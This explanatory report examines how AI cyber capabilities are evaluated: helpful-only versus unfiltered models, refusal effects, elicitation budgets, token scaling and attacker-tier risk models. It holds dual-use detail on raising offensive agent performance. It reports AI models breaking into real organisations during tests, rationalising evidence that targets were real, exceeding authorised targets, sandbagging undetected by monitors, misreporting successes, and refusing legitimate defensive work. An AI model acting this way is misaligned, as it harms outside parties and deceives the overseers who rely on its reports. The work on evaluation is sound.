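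Anthropic's cyber results for its recent models come from finished models with the filters off. In the system card for version 5.1, Anthropic states that it tests the final version of a model unless it specifies otherwise. It describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but reports that the model refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 evidently still has trained refusals, so it isn't a helpful-only model. The blogger onyxdigital points out in *It was in the system card* that Anthropic noted for all four Opus 5 cyber benchmarks that it had run them with safeguards or default mitigations off.

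Anthropic uses helpful-only models to test whether AI could run political influence campaigns. The finished version of Opus 5 refused that work, so Anthropic could get a result only from the helpful-only version. It found that this version was well short of being able to run a campaign by itself. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for one of Anthropic's risk thresholds, but the company called that result inconclusive because the test used simulated people.

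On hacking tasks that look like ordinary security work, a helpful-only model and a finished model without filters may score about the same. Mythos 5.1, with its trained refusals in place, achieved the best cyber results of any Claude model. The two would probably differ more on tasks with an openly criminal purpose.

Anthropic sometimes tests several versions of a model for dangerous abilities. For Opus 4.6, it checked 1,000 transcripts from these tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's explanation that the transcripts came from two partly trained versions, the final model, and a helpful-only one. Outside testers may also receive a model trained against harmful behaviour, one without that training, or both.

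OpenAI ran the safety and jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the finished model without its production safeguards. That suits those tests, which measure how well the trained refusals hold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, tests of dangerous abilities should use a version that almost never refuses the test tasks. This version may or may not be a separate model.

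AISI tests the model versions that developers supply, which sometimes have different safeguards from the public versions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, they compared it with closed models "with their safeguards off", which could mean either helpful-only models or finished models without filters. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 specified that the closed models had only their filters turned off.

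According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers must give independent evaluators adequate access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safety mitigations.

### Why not test the public version?

Refusals can make a test impossible to finish. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 offensive hacking tasks. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete its cyber benchmark on that model. SaferAI still concluded that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but the cyber comparison can't be based on a full run of the benchmark.

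A test that does finish may still reveal little. Suppose a model solves a share *s* of the tasks and refuses a share *r*. If it had refused nothing, its score *a* would have been somewhere in this range:

*s* ≤ *a* ≤ *s* + *r*

The lower limit assumes the model would have failed every task it refused, and the upper limit assumes it would have solved them all. A model that refuses half of the tasks and solves 20% of the total could therefore have a true score anywhere from 20% to 70%. Testers can't safely narrow the range by looking at the tasks the model accepted, because it probably refused the ones that looked most like attacks.

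In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave seven closed and three open-weight models 430 tasks based on known flaws in real software and on hacking puzzles. Each task had separate requests to explain the flaw, demonstrate it and build an exploit. Five of the seven closed models refused every request that the researchers classed as risky. For those models, *s* is 0 and *r* is 100%, so the test doesn't measure their ability to carry out such requests.

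The open-weight models rarely refused and succeeded on 59–64% of the risky requests that the researchers could check. Read as measures of skill, these results would imply that open-weight models can build exploits and the leading closed models can't.

The same five closed models also refused 28–62% of the requests classed as safe. Some of those refusals are open to dispute, because any two of the experts who rated the demonstrations agreed on whether one was safe or risky only 82% of the time.

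Filters can also make it unclear which model a score reflects. A test of Fable may partly measure Opus 4.8, which usually answers the requests that Fable's filters block.

A low score from a helpful-only model doesn't prove low ability, because removing refusals and filters doesn't guarantee that the model will perform as well as it can. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. AISI had also found that models can sometimes underperform when told to, but by December 2025 it had no evidence of a model doing so spontaneously.

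### The argument for a stand-in

The case for using a helpful-only model to represent a state attacker goes roughly like this:

1. A state can get a model of this quality without safeguards.
2. The helpful-only version is as capable as the state's copy would be.
3. So the helpful-only version's score limits how much the state can gain.

Every state can download an open-weight model and, as CAISI notes, get around its safeguards. Testers can do the same, so they don't need a stand-in and can directly test the model an intelligence service might run.

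Whether a state can get a closed model is much less certain, because most governments would have to steal it or be given it. In September 2026, Iran could download GLM-5.3. An assessor who assumed that Iran had a copy of Mythos 5.1 instead would have credited it with more than four times GLM-5.3's success rate on ExploitBench.

For most states, a new closed model's score is better treated as a forecast of what their hackers could do with a free model four to seven months later, if the capability lag stays in that range. The American government can get models by agreement with their developers, so its hackers may already have that capability on release day.

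The claim of equal ability holds up fairly well for the refusals themselves. When Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals, the model lost little of its hacking ability.

But a developer can also limit a model's hacking ability by not training it to hack. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many general tests but is weaker at offensive hacking, in part because Anthropic avoided relevant training. On nine hacking challenges from Irregular, Opus 5 solved 33.7% on average and Mythos 5 solved 47.0%, onyxdigital reports. Mythos 5 may also be the larger model, so training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A helpful-only version of Opus 5 would lack the same training, but a state that stole the weights could add it.

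### Is the score a ceiling or a floor?

Even if a state has the model, its score doesn't put an upper limit on the state's gain. Let *q* be the model's success rate when it works alone against some set of targets, and *p* the success rate of the state's own team without it. The state can always run the model exactly as the testers did, or ignore it. With the model, the state should therefore succeed at least as often as the better of the two:

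max(*q*, *p*) − *p* ≤ uplift ≤ 1 − *p*

In a hypothetical case where the model succeeds 40% of the time and the team 30%, the uplift is at least 10 percentage points and could be as high as 70.

The model's score affects only the lower limit. The upper limit depends on how good the state's hackers already are, which outsiders rarely know. The lower limit also holds only for targets like those in the test. Most tests have no defenders, and alert defenders would reduce *q*.

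For an amateur who can't add anything to the model, a score professional testers achieved may well be close to the upper limit. The same score can therefore overstate the danger from an amateur and understate the danger from a state.

### What could a state add?

An intelligence service could tell the model about security flaws that the service has already found. Saebo and colleagues tested something similar by asking DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro to build exploits with and without a working demonstration of the flaw. The table groups the tasks by how close the demonstration already was to an attack.

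| Demonstration supplied | Model | Exploits built without it | Exploits built with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives strong control, but not a finished attack | DeepSeek | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gives strong control, but not a finished attack | MiMo | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Almost or already a finished attack | DeepSeek | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| Almost or already a finished attack | MiMo | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

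The lower half of the table mostly shows that a model can copy an attack it has been given. The upper half is more informative because the models still had work to do. With a demonstration, MiMo's success rate there rose from 46% to 75%, although 24 tasks are too few for a precise figure. Both models also used far fewer tokens. A state with a private collection of half-finished exploits could expect some of the same benefit, which a public benchmark wouldn't show.

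Better software around the model can help as well. Tencent (2026) reports that GLM-5.1 solved 84.0% of CyberGym's tasks when it ran in the company's own system, in which a manager agent directs several others. Z.ai had published a score of 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code. Tencent's figure is almost equal to the 84.5% that Z.ai later reported for GLM-5.3, two versions newer. Each company tested its own product, so the comparison may not be quite fair, but a state could certainly afford to build such a system. (How much effort testers should put into matching it is a separate problem.)

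A state also has people who can help when the model gets stuck. OpenAI rates a model Critical for hacking if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Both conditions describe a model working nearly alone. A model that needed an expert's help for ten minutes a day might miss the threshold and still be extremely useful to an agency that employs hundreds of experts.

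### Training a model to attack

Testers can more closely approximate what a state could do by training the model for attacks. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call *malicious fine-tuning*, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

The researchers first removed gpt-oss's refusals by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. They then had it practise hacking puzzles in an environment where it could write and run code, and rewarded it for solving them. They compared the trained model with other open-weight and closed models. Even after this training, gpt-oss was worse at hacking than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold for cyber risk. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the gpt-oss weights.

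The model in OpenAI's study is a stronger stand-in than a helpful-only model because it had some of the training that a capable attacker would do. OpenAI also had excellent staff and tools for the job. But it was judging a product that it wanted to release, and it didn't have an intelligence service's private exploits to train on. The study also provides little evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

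The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests that further training can now improve a model's hacking ability substantially. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and that the model's ability to build exploits then improved more than the company had intended.

Anyone who tested GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and treated its score as an upper limit would have been wrong by August. GLM-5.2's weights were public, so a state with enough GPUs and skilled researchers could have attempted similar training, and might have gone further than Z.ai, which was mainly trying to build a better programming model. But some of the improvement may have come from Z.ai's large and varied set of general programming tasks, which would take a long time to reproduce.

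Fasano and colleagues' later tests of GLM-5.3 were narrower than OpenAI's study. A model that has only had its refusals removed is closer to a helpful-only model than to one trained for attacks.

An attack-trained model would also be unusually attractive to thieves, who would have no refusals to remove and less training to do. Developers have reason to guard even ordinary internal versions. OpenAI now encrypts saved versions of Astra and limits who can use them.

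### Tests that reached real organisations

Running capable models without safeguards has already harmed outsiders. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What happened |
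|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then got into a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |

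Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

The models ran without their cyber safeguards, which Anthropic describes as standard for capability tests. Removing the safeguards makes such tests informative, but Anthropic later found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would also have prevented the incidents.

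Anthropic first described the four incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now puts more of the blame on the models, which tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is independently investigating all four incidents.

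The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also happened during a cyber evaluation. Saebo and colleagues write that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its defence because leading closed models refused to help with critical work. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. It cautions that a model that never fails its tests may still be unreliable elsewhere, partly because models may recognise when they are being tested.

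Government testers have had trouble as well. AISI reported an incident during its own tests of Mythos 5, which Anthropic plans to examine separately.

Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet conditions such as isolated networks and constant monitoring before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Small research groups may struggle to afford these. If only developers and a few government institutes can run these tests, outsiders will find it harder to check claims about what a closed model could do for a state.

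## How much effort should testers spend to match an attacker?

Testers can match most criminals' spending on tokens and repeated attempts for a few thousand dollars, so they have little reason to spend less. A state's experts and private training are much harder to match.

### What does elicitation cost?

Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, has several parts, and an attacker may have the resources for some but not others.

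| Part | Rough cost | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Hours of someone's time | Every tier, though an amateur may not know what to ask |
| Public agent software | Free | Every tier |
| Custom agent software | $10,000 a month for a good programmer | OC3 and above, or a skilled OC2 hacker working alone |
| Tokens for one long attempt | $10–85 | Every tier |
| Repeated attempts | The cost of one attempt times the number | About ten long ones at OC1, thousands at OC3 |
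| Fine-tuning | Under $36 for a small experiment, up to $500,000 for a business | Small jobs at every tier, large ones at OC3 and above |
| Expert help | Months of professionals' time | OC3 and above |

The figure for the programmer's pay is what Conti's best-paid programmers earned, and the highest figure for fine-tuning is Sysdig's estimate. An OC1 attacker can pay for several long attempts but may not notice when the agent goes wrong. An OC3 group has ten experienced professionals who would probably notice.

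One team's work can also save others money. If someone published a set-up as efficient as AISI's best one, which needed about an eighth of the usual tokens, an amateur could use it for free.

AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside agent software raised success on a programming benchmark by almost 40% over a basic set-up. The gap later narrowed, but AISI couldn't tell whether models needed less help or the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference.

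### More tokens per attempt

Testers usually stop an attempt when the model has used a fixed number of tokens. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular let models run much longer than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million. The average attempt cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

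Each time AISI doubled the token limit, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, at about 5 points each. If the pattern continued, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5 after that another 100 million.

The limit also affects how long a task a model appears able to complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, frontier models can complete tasks that take an expert about 2 hours, at an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, the estimate is 14 hours. That figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

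*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) has the most detailed results. It uses AISI's records of ten models that attempted 71 hacking puzzles, five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at that limit, so even these scores understate what they could do.

McFadyen and colleagues also looked at "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, where five models had up to 100 million tokens. Three were still making progress when the tokens ran out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving, probably because it couldn't do the next steps. Mythos Preview had also levelled off, after completing most of the steps.

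An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported that no model could finish it.

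### A 40% improvement for $36

An attacker can also spend money to improve the agent. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an agent would improve with eight GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, which cost less than $36. The agent had no help from people or a stronger model.

The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a small open-weight model, and solved 58% of 36 test puzzles on average in a single attempt. Within the $36 budget, the researchers raised its success rate by more than 40%. If that figure is relative to the 58%, the agent ended up solving more than 81%. They compared five methods:

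- repeating the whole attempt
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- training the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow

Rewriting the instructions worked best. Training the model also helped, even with only 33 successful attempts to train on. Longer training made its attempts more alike, so repeated attempts achieved less.

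The puzzles came from a competition for high school students, and the model is now old, so the 40% is weak evidence of how much a 2026 model would improve. The study still shows that an attacker with very little money can improve an agent after its developer has tested it.

The methods that use the least computing power require a target that the attacker can reset. An attacker can try to break a downloaded program again and again, but a company's login page may lock an account after a few failures. For targets that can't be reset, Wei and colleagues counted only one attempt. The attacker can still train the model or redesign its workflow beforehand, but those methods use more computing power.

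### What do repeated attempts add?

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, so *p* is about 12.2%. The formula gives a 48% chance of at least one success in five attempts and 93% in twenty.

The number of attempts a test allows can change a model's score. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per task when it tested o3 and o4-mini in 2025, while Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 12.2% chance of solving a task on each attempt would have a 79% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts, and a 98% chance in 30.

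But the formula probably overstates GLM-5.3's chances by a lot. The 12.2% is an average over 41 flaws, and some flaws are harder to exploit than others. These invented cases all have the same average:

| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | Five attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2% on every flaw | 12% | 48% | 93% |
| 50% on 10 flaws, 0% on 31 | 12% | 24% | 24% |
| 100% on 5 flaws, 0% on 36 | 12% | 12% | 12% |

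More attempts make no difference if the model always exploits a flaw or never can. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the more general point that extra computing has little effect when tasks are too easy or too hard.

Testers can avoid this error by calculating the chance of success on each task separately and then averaging, as Wei and colleagues did. They also need to make enough attempts at each task. If a model's true success rate on a task is 1%, there is a 90% chance that ten attempts will all fail, and testers may conclude that the model can't do the task. An attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts would cost $25,500 at $85 each, which an OC3 group could easily afford.

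The table is for an attacker who needs to exploit one particular flaw. An attacker who can use any of the 41 is much better off. In the last row, an attacker who tried one flaw after another would need only seven attempts on average to find one that works. Criminals who will attack any poorly defended firm are in a similar position, while a spy who wants one ministry's files usually isn't.

Repeated attempts also help only if the attacker can tell which one worked. This is often easy in hacking. For example, a password either opens an account or doesn't. But AISI's tests gave the model immediate confirmation when it succeeded, while a real attacker may have to check.

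McFadyen and colleagues let models retry difficult academic questions. Scores rose 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't. The researchers didn't make this comparison for hacking, where the difference may be smaller because a model can often check its own work.

Claude's output to GTG-1002, the Chinese state group, included false claims, and checking claims like these can take much of a person's time. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 167 hours to check 1,000 claimed successes.

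### How many attempts does a budget buy?

The table divides RAND's budgets by $85, the price AISI gives for a 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" with Claude Opus. Attackers also have other expenses, so the last column shows the result if they spend a tenth of the budget on the model.

| Tier | Budget | Runs for the whole budget | Runs for a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 11 | 1 |
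| OC2 | $10,000 | 117 | 11 |
| OC3 | $1 million | 11,764 | 1,176 |
| OC4 | $10 million | 117,647 | 11,764 |

An attacker who doesn't pay the official price gets more runs for the same money. The reseller Poison Claude charged 5–15% of that price, so $1,000 would buy 78 to 235 runs there, and a thief with a stolen key may pay nothing.

An OC3 group would rarely need thousands of attempts at one target. It could make 20 attempts at each of 588 networks, which fits the way ransomware groups work.

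Longer tasks use up a budget faster. AISI finds that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes weeks. At $0.85 per million tokens, the rate in the $85 run, a billion tokens cost $850. An OC1 attacker could try a billion-token task once at most, while an OC3 group could try it more than 1,000 times. AISI has not yet published the full analysis, and individual tasks vary a lot.

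Many hacking tasks cost little to attempt. In *StealthBench* (2026), which measures whether agents can attack without drawing attention, GLM-5.2 solved 103 of 119 tasks at $0.27 per run. That works out to $0.31 per solution, or $0.54 per solution that a panel of AI models also judged stealthy, which implies that only about 60 of the 103 passed the stealth check. An amateur could therefore afford many attempts at tasks like these, but might get caught before finishing them.

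### Where does more money stop helping?

Irregular suggests measuring the *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very low token limit, almost every attempt fails, so the cost per success is high. Raising the limit lowers it at first because more attempts succeed, but eventually raises it again because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

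In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on 39 hacking puzzles, with three attempts at each puzzle. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 76.1% of attempts with a spending cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. Including the money spent on failed attempts, each success cost about $0.34 under the lower cap. The additional successes under the higher cap cost about $1.53 each, more than four times as much.

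A cost of $1.53 is trivial to an attacker with a valuable target. A ransomware affiliate who expects to earn $47,700 from a victim has little reason to care whether a successful break-in costs $100 or $1,000 in tokens. Testers can therefore use the cheapest point on the curve to plan a test, but not to determine when an attacker would give up.

How an attacker divides the money can matter more than the total. The $85 that pays for one run of 100 million tokens would also pay for ten runs of 10 million. The ten short runs would not finish the attack in "The Last Ones", because no model has done it with fewer than 30 million tokens. But on a short puzzle that the model solves one time in five, ten attempts would probably be better than one long run.

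Defenders can also make further spending pointless. Suppose that each attempt has a 12.2% chance of success, and that each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The attacker's total chance of getting in is

0.122 ÷ (1 − 0.878 × 0.8) ≈ 41%

however many attempts the budget allows. Without defenders, twenty attempts would give 93%. Results from AISI's undefended networks say little about this limit.

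More tokens don't help much against refusals either. In a test by Kassianik and colleagues, Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. But the test ended each attempt at the first refusal, while an attacker would probably rephrase and try again.

### What do Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta say about matching attackers?

All three companies say tests should reflect the attackers who might misuse a model. Zhang quotes the versions of their safety policies current in April 2026.

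Microsoft says that the resources testers use for elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors". Testers could therefore use fewer resources than a state would and estimate what more would achieve. They would need results at several resource levels, because a single score doesn't show how performance changes with resources.

When testing its models, OpenAI aims for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors" and also considers what access those actors are likely to have. This is a demanding standard based on the strongest expected attacker, so the results don't show what a weaker attacker could do.

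Meta wants to simulate "competent, incentivized adversaries" whose abilities match how it releases the model. It also considers what an attack would cost and whether the attacker could get enough computing power. Meta's statement gives testers the most reason of the three to treat an open-weight release differently from a closed service, since people who download the weights can fine-tune them.

None of these statements gives a number of tokens or attempts. Zhang, for example, asks whether 5 or 100 attempts would better reflect an attacker's time and money. An unusually specific policy from Magic, a smaller AI company, describes a malicious actor with three months, $1 million of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. At $85 a run, that budget would pay for 11,764 attempts.

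Zhang proposes that, before running a test, testers choose which attacker to simulate and record how much elicitation that attacker could do. Testers might try only prompts and jailbreaks to simulate someone with basic skills, but would add fine-tuning and custom software for an expert. Committing to this in advance would make it harder for a company to choose the level of effort that gives a convenient result.

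### Maximum effort or matched effort?

The case for maximum effort is that attackers keep improving after a model's release. They can write and share better agent software, and train open-weight models further. Tokens also tend to get cheaper, so an attempt that only a gang can afford today may be affordable for an amateur next year. A test based on what an amateur can do today may therefore soon be out of date, and this matters most for open-weight models.

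Even tests that look generous may not match an attacker's effort. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve. An attacker who built software for one kind of target might do better.

The argument for matching testers' effort to the attacker's is that the results are easier to interpret. If a model breaks into a simulated network after experts have spent weeks working on it, that doesn't show that a novice with $1,000 could get the same result. Treating the experts' result as an estimate for the novice could greatly exaggerate the uplift from AI, especially if much less effort went into the comparison without AI. McFadyen and colleagues note that low-budget results are informative about attackers with few resources.

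A fixed, modest level of effort also makes models easier to compare. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress on its narrow tasks, and says that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the best models solved so many of the tasks that AISI could no longer measure how long a task they could complete. But AISI also found that, for models released over the past year, progress looked about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

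For tokens and attempts, testers can largely avoid choosing between the two kinds of attacker. They can run a model with a high limit, record when each success occurs, and work out what a lower limit would have allowed. Kassianik and colleagues got their result for the $0.80 cap this way. Their agents had no information about their spending limit, so a lower cap wouldn't have changed their behaviour before they reached it.

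Testing this way is fairly cheap. Ten runs of "The Last Ones" at $85 each cost $850, less than the budget of a single OC1 operation. Five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost about $3,550 at AISI's average of $10 per attempt. Testers' salaries probably cost far more than the tokens.

The same method doesn't work for prompts, agent software, fine-tuning or expert help, because these change what the model does from the start. Testers have to run each of those set-ups separately, and they can't try every combination.

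Testers will not make the 117,647 runs that an OC4 operation could pay for. They could extrapolate, as Microsoft suggests, but a success rate that rises by 5 points with each doubling must level off before it reaches 100%, and nobody knows in advance where. They would also have to guess what 100 skilled people could get out of the model in a year, and results from agents working alone with different token budgets are a poor guide to that.

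## Which model condition should be tested for which attacker?

To assess the risk from most criminals, testers should measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards on the version the developer sells, and how much an attacker gains by doing so. For a state that might have the model's weights, they should test a version without safeguards that has had further training in cyberattacks. Few AI developers make clear in their published policies which attacker their cyber tests represent.

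### Which attackers do developers name?

Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies of twelve developers, as of April 2026. For cyber attacks he found these:

| Developer | Attacker named |
|---|---|
| Amazon | "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | "Even a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | "well-resourced state actors" |
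| Magic | A malicious expert, or a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | No attacker, but a comparison with expert teams that need a month or more |
| Microsoft | Several, from a "low-skilled actor" to "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
| OpenAI | "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers" |
| Anthropic, Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | None |

Most of these labels are too vague to design a test around. For example, Zhang asks what separates low skill from medium skill and what makes an attacker well-resourced.

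The Google entry comes from a September 2025 version. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, the cyber threshold doesn't specify an attacker. Google mentions state actors only when it explains how well developers should guard the weights, so it is describing who might steal them rather than the attackers its cyber tests simulate. Its threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons does specify "low to medium resourced actors".

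For a model that reaches the cyber threshold, Google recommends security designed to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It argues that stronger protection probably isn't worth the harm to innovation, because defenders could use automation and society could adapt. Google therefore accepts some risk that a state will steal such a model, which is a good reason to test what a state could do with it.

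OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. A model reaches the middle of the policy's three cyber tiers if it gives substantial uplift to "small organizations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A small organization could be a ransomware gang or a small contractor working for a state, and the two may have very different access. OpenAI's descriptions may also change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

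The policies are vague about much else too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, although Zhang later found that its policies named no cyber attacker. The scores cover only the written policies, and a company may test more carefully than its policy requires.

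### Describing an attacker by six attributes

Zhang's remedy is to describe each attacker by six attributes, with four or five tiers for each. One of his examples is a criminal group of five people who want quick money:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Writes prompts in an existing app | Does what experts thought impossible | Builds software around models |
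| Prior knowledge of hacking | None | Mastery and invention | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | A few people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | Its own purpose-built systems |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million |
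| Time | Under a day | Over six months | One day to a week |

On RAND's OC scale, skill, headcount, money and time increase together. Zhang's attributes can vary separately, so they can describe a gang with plenty of money but little hacking knowledge. He suggests that tests for such gangs should measure whether a model speeds up research on targets and reduces the expertise an attack needs.

The attributes allow 12,500 combinations (five attributes with five tiers and one with four), so testers still have to choose a few. The boundaries between tiers also take some judgement. Zhang says the criminal group he describes rents its infrastructure, yet he puts it in a tier for attackers who own theirs. He based the time tiers partly on how long intruders stay in a network before detection, a median of 14 days in 2025. That excludes preparation time, and he treats the figures only as rough guides.

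The taxonomy has no attribute for an attacker's access to closed models. Zhang had less need of one because he wrote mainly about open-weight models, which anyone can download. But two groups with the same six ratings could get very different help from a closed model if one of them had stolen an approved tester's login, so testers should record the attacker's access separately.

Zhang proposes that developers record their chosen attacker in a public registry before they know a test's results. Outside auditors would check that the test matched the description.

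### From a benchmark score to an expected loss

Murray and colleagues go further and estimate how much damage AI-assisted attackers would do. They start by fixing an attacker, a target and a method. In one scenario, an OC3 group attacks small companies with ransomware, getting in through software that is exposed to the internet. They then multiply four quantities to get the expected loss per year:

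expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. The steps include getting in, gaining more privileges and moving between machines. They assume that every step has to work, so the chance of success is

P(success) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *s*ₙ₋₁)

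where each term is the chance that a step works if the one before it did.

Small improvements at each step of an attack can combine to make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack has three steps with invented success rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, so the whole attack succeeds 12% of the time. If a model adds 10 percentage points to each step, the attack succeeds 21% of the time, a 75% increase. If 100 groups each make 20 attempts and each success causes $100,000 of damage, the expected loss rises from $24 million to $42 million. If the model also lets each group make 30 attempts, the expected loss reaches $63 million.

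No data connect a benchmark score to these success rates, so Murray and colleagues rely on experts' estimates. They take two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real vulnerabilities), and rank the tasks by difficulty. They then ask the experts how likely the attacker would be to complete a given step with a model that could solve every task up to a particular one. They ask similar questions about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

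Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited answered these questions for the ransomware scenario. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. After discussing their answers, they estimated everything again. Murray and colleagues then drew many random values from the experts' ranges to find how uncertain the total loss was.

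The other eight scenarios had no such panel, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two methods, Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But some of its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two methods' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

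Some of the results look like errors in the method. In the OC5 espionage scenario, the best AI models of 2025 *reduced* the expected loss. Claude's answers cited the trouble that unreliable tools might cause skilled spies, but its ranges were also narrower than those the researchers had used for attacks without AI, and that alone lowered the average. Only one scenario, for OC3, had a human panel, so the estimates for amateurs and states, whose access to models differs most, depend on simulated experts.

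Because this risk model assumes full access for every attacker, Murray and colleagues suggest adding a term for the probability that an attacker actually gets it. That probability, *g*, should apply only to the extra loss, because an attacker without access can still attack in the old way. If *L*₀ is the loss without the model and *L*₁ the loss when every attacker has it,

expected loss = *L*₀ + *g*(*L*₁ − *L*₀)

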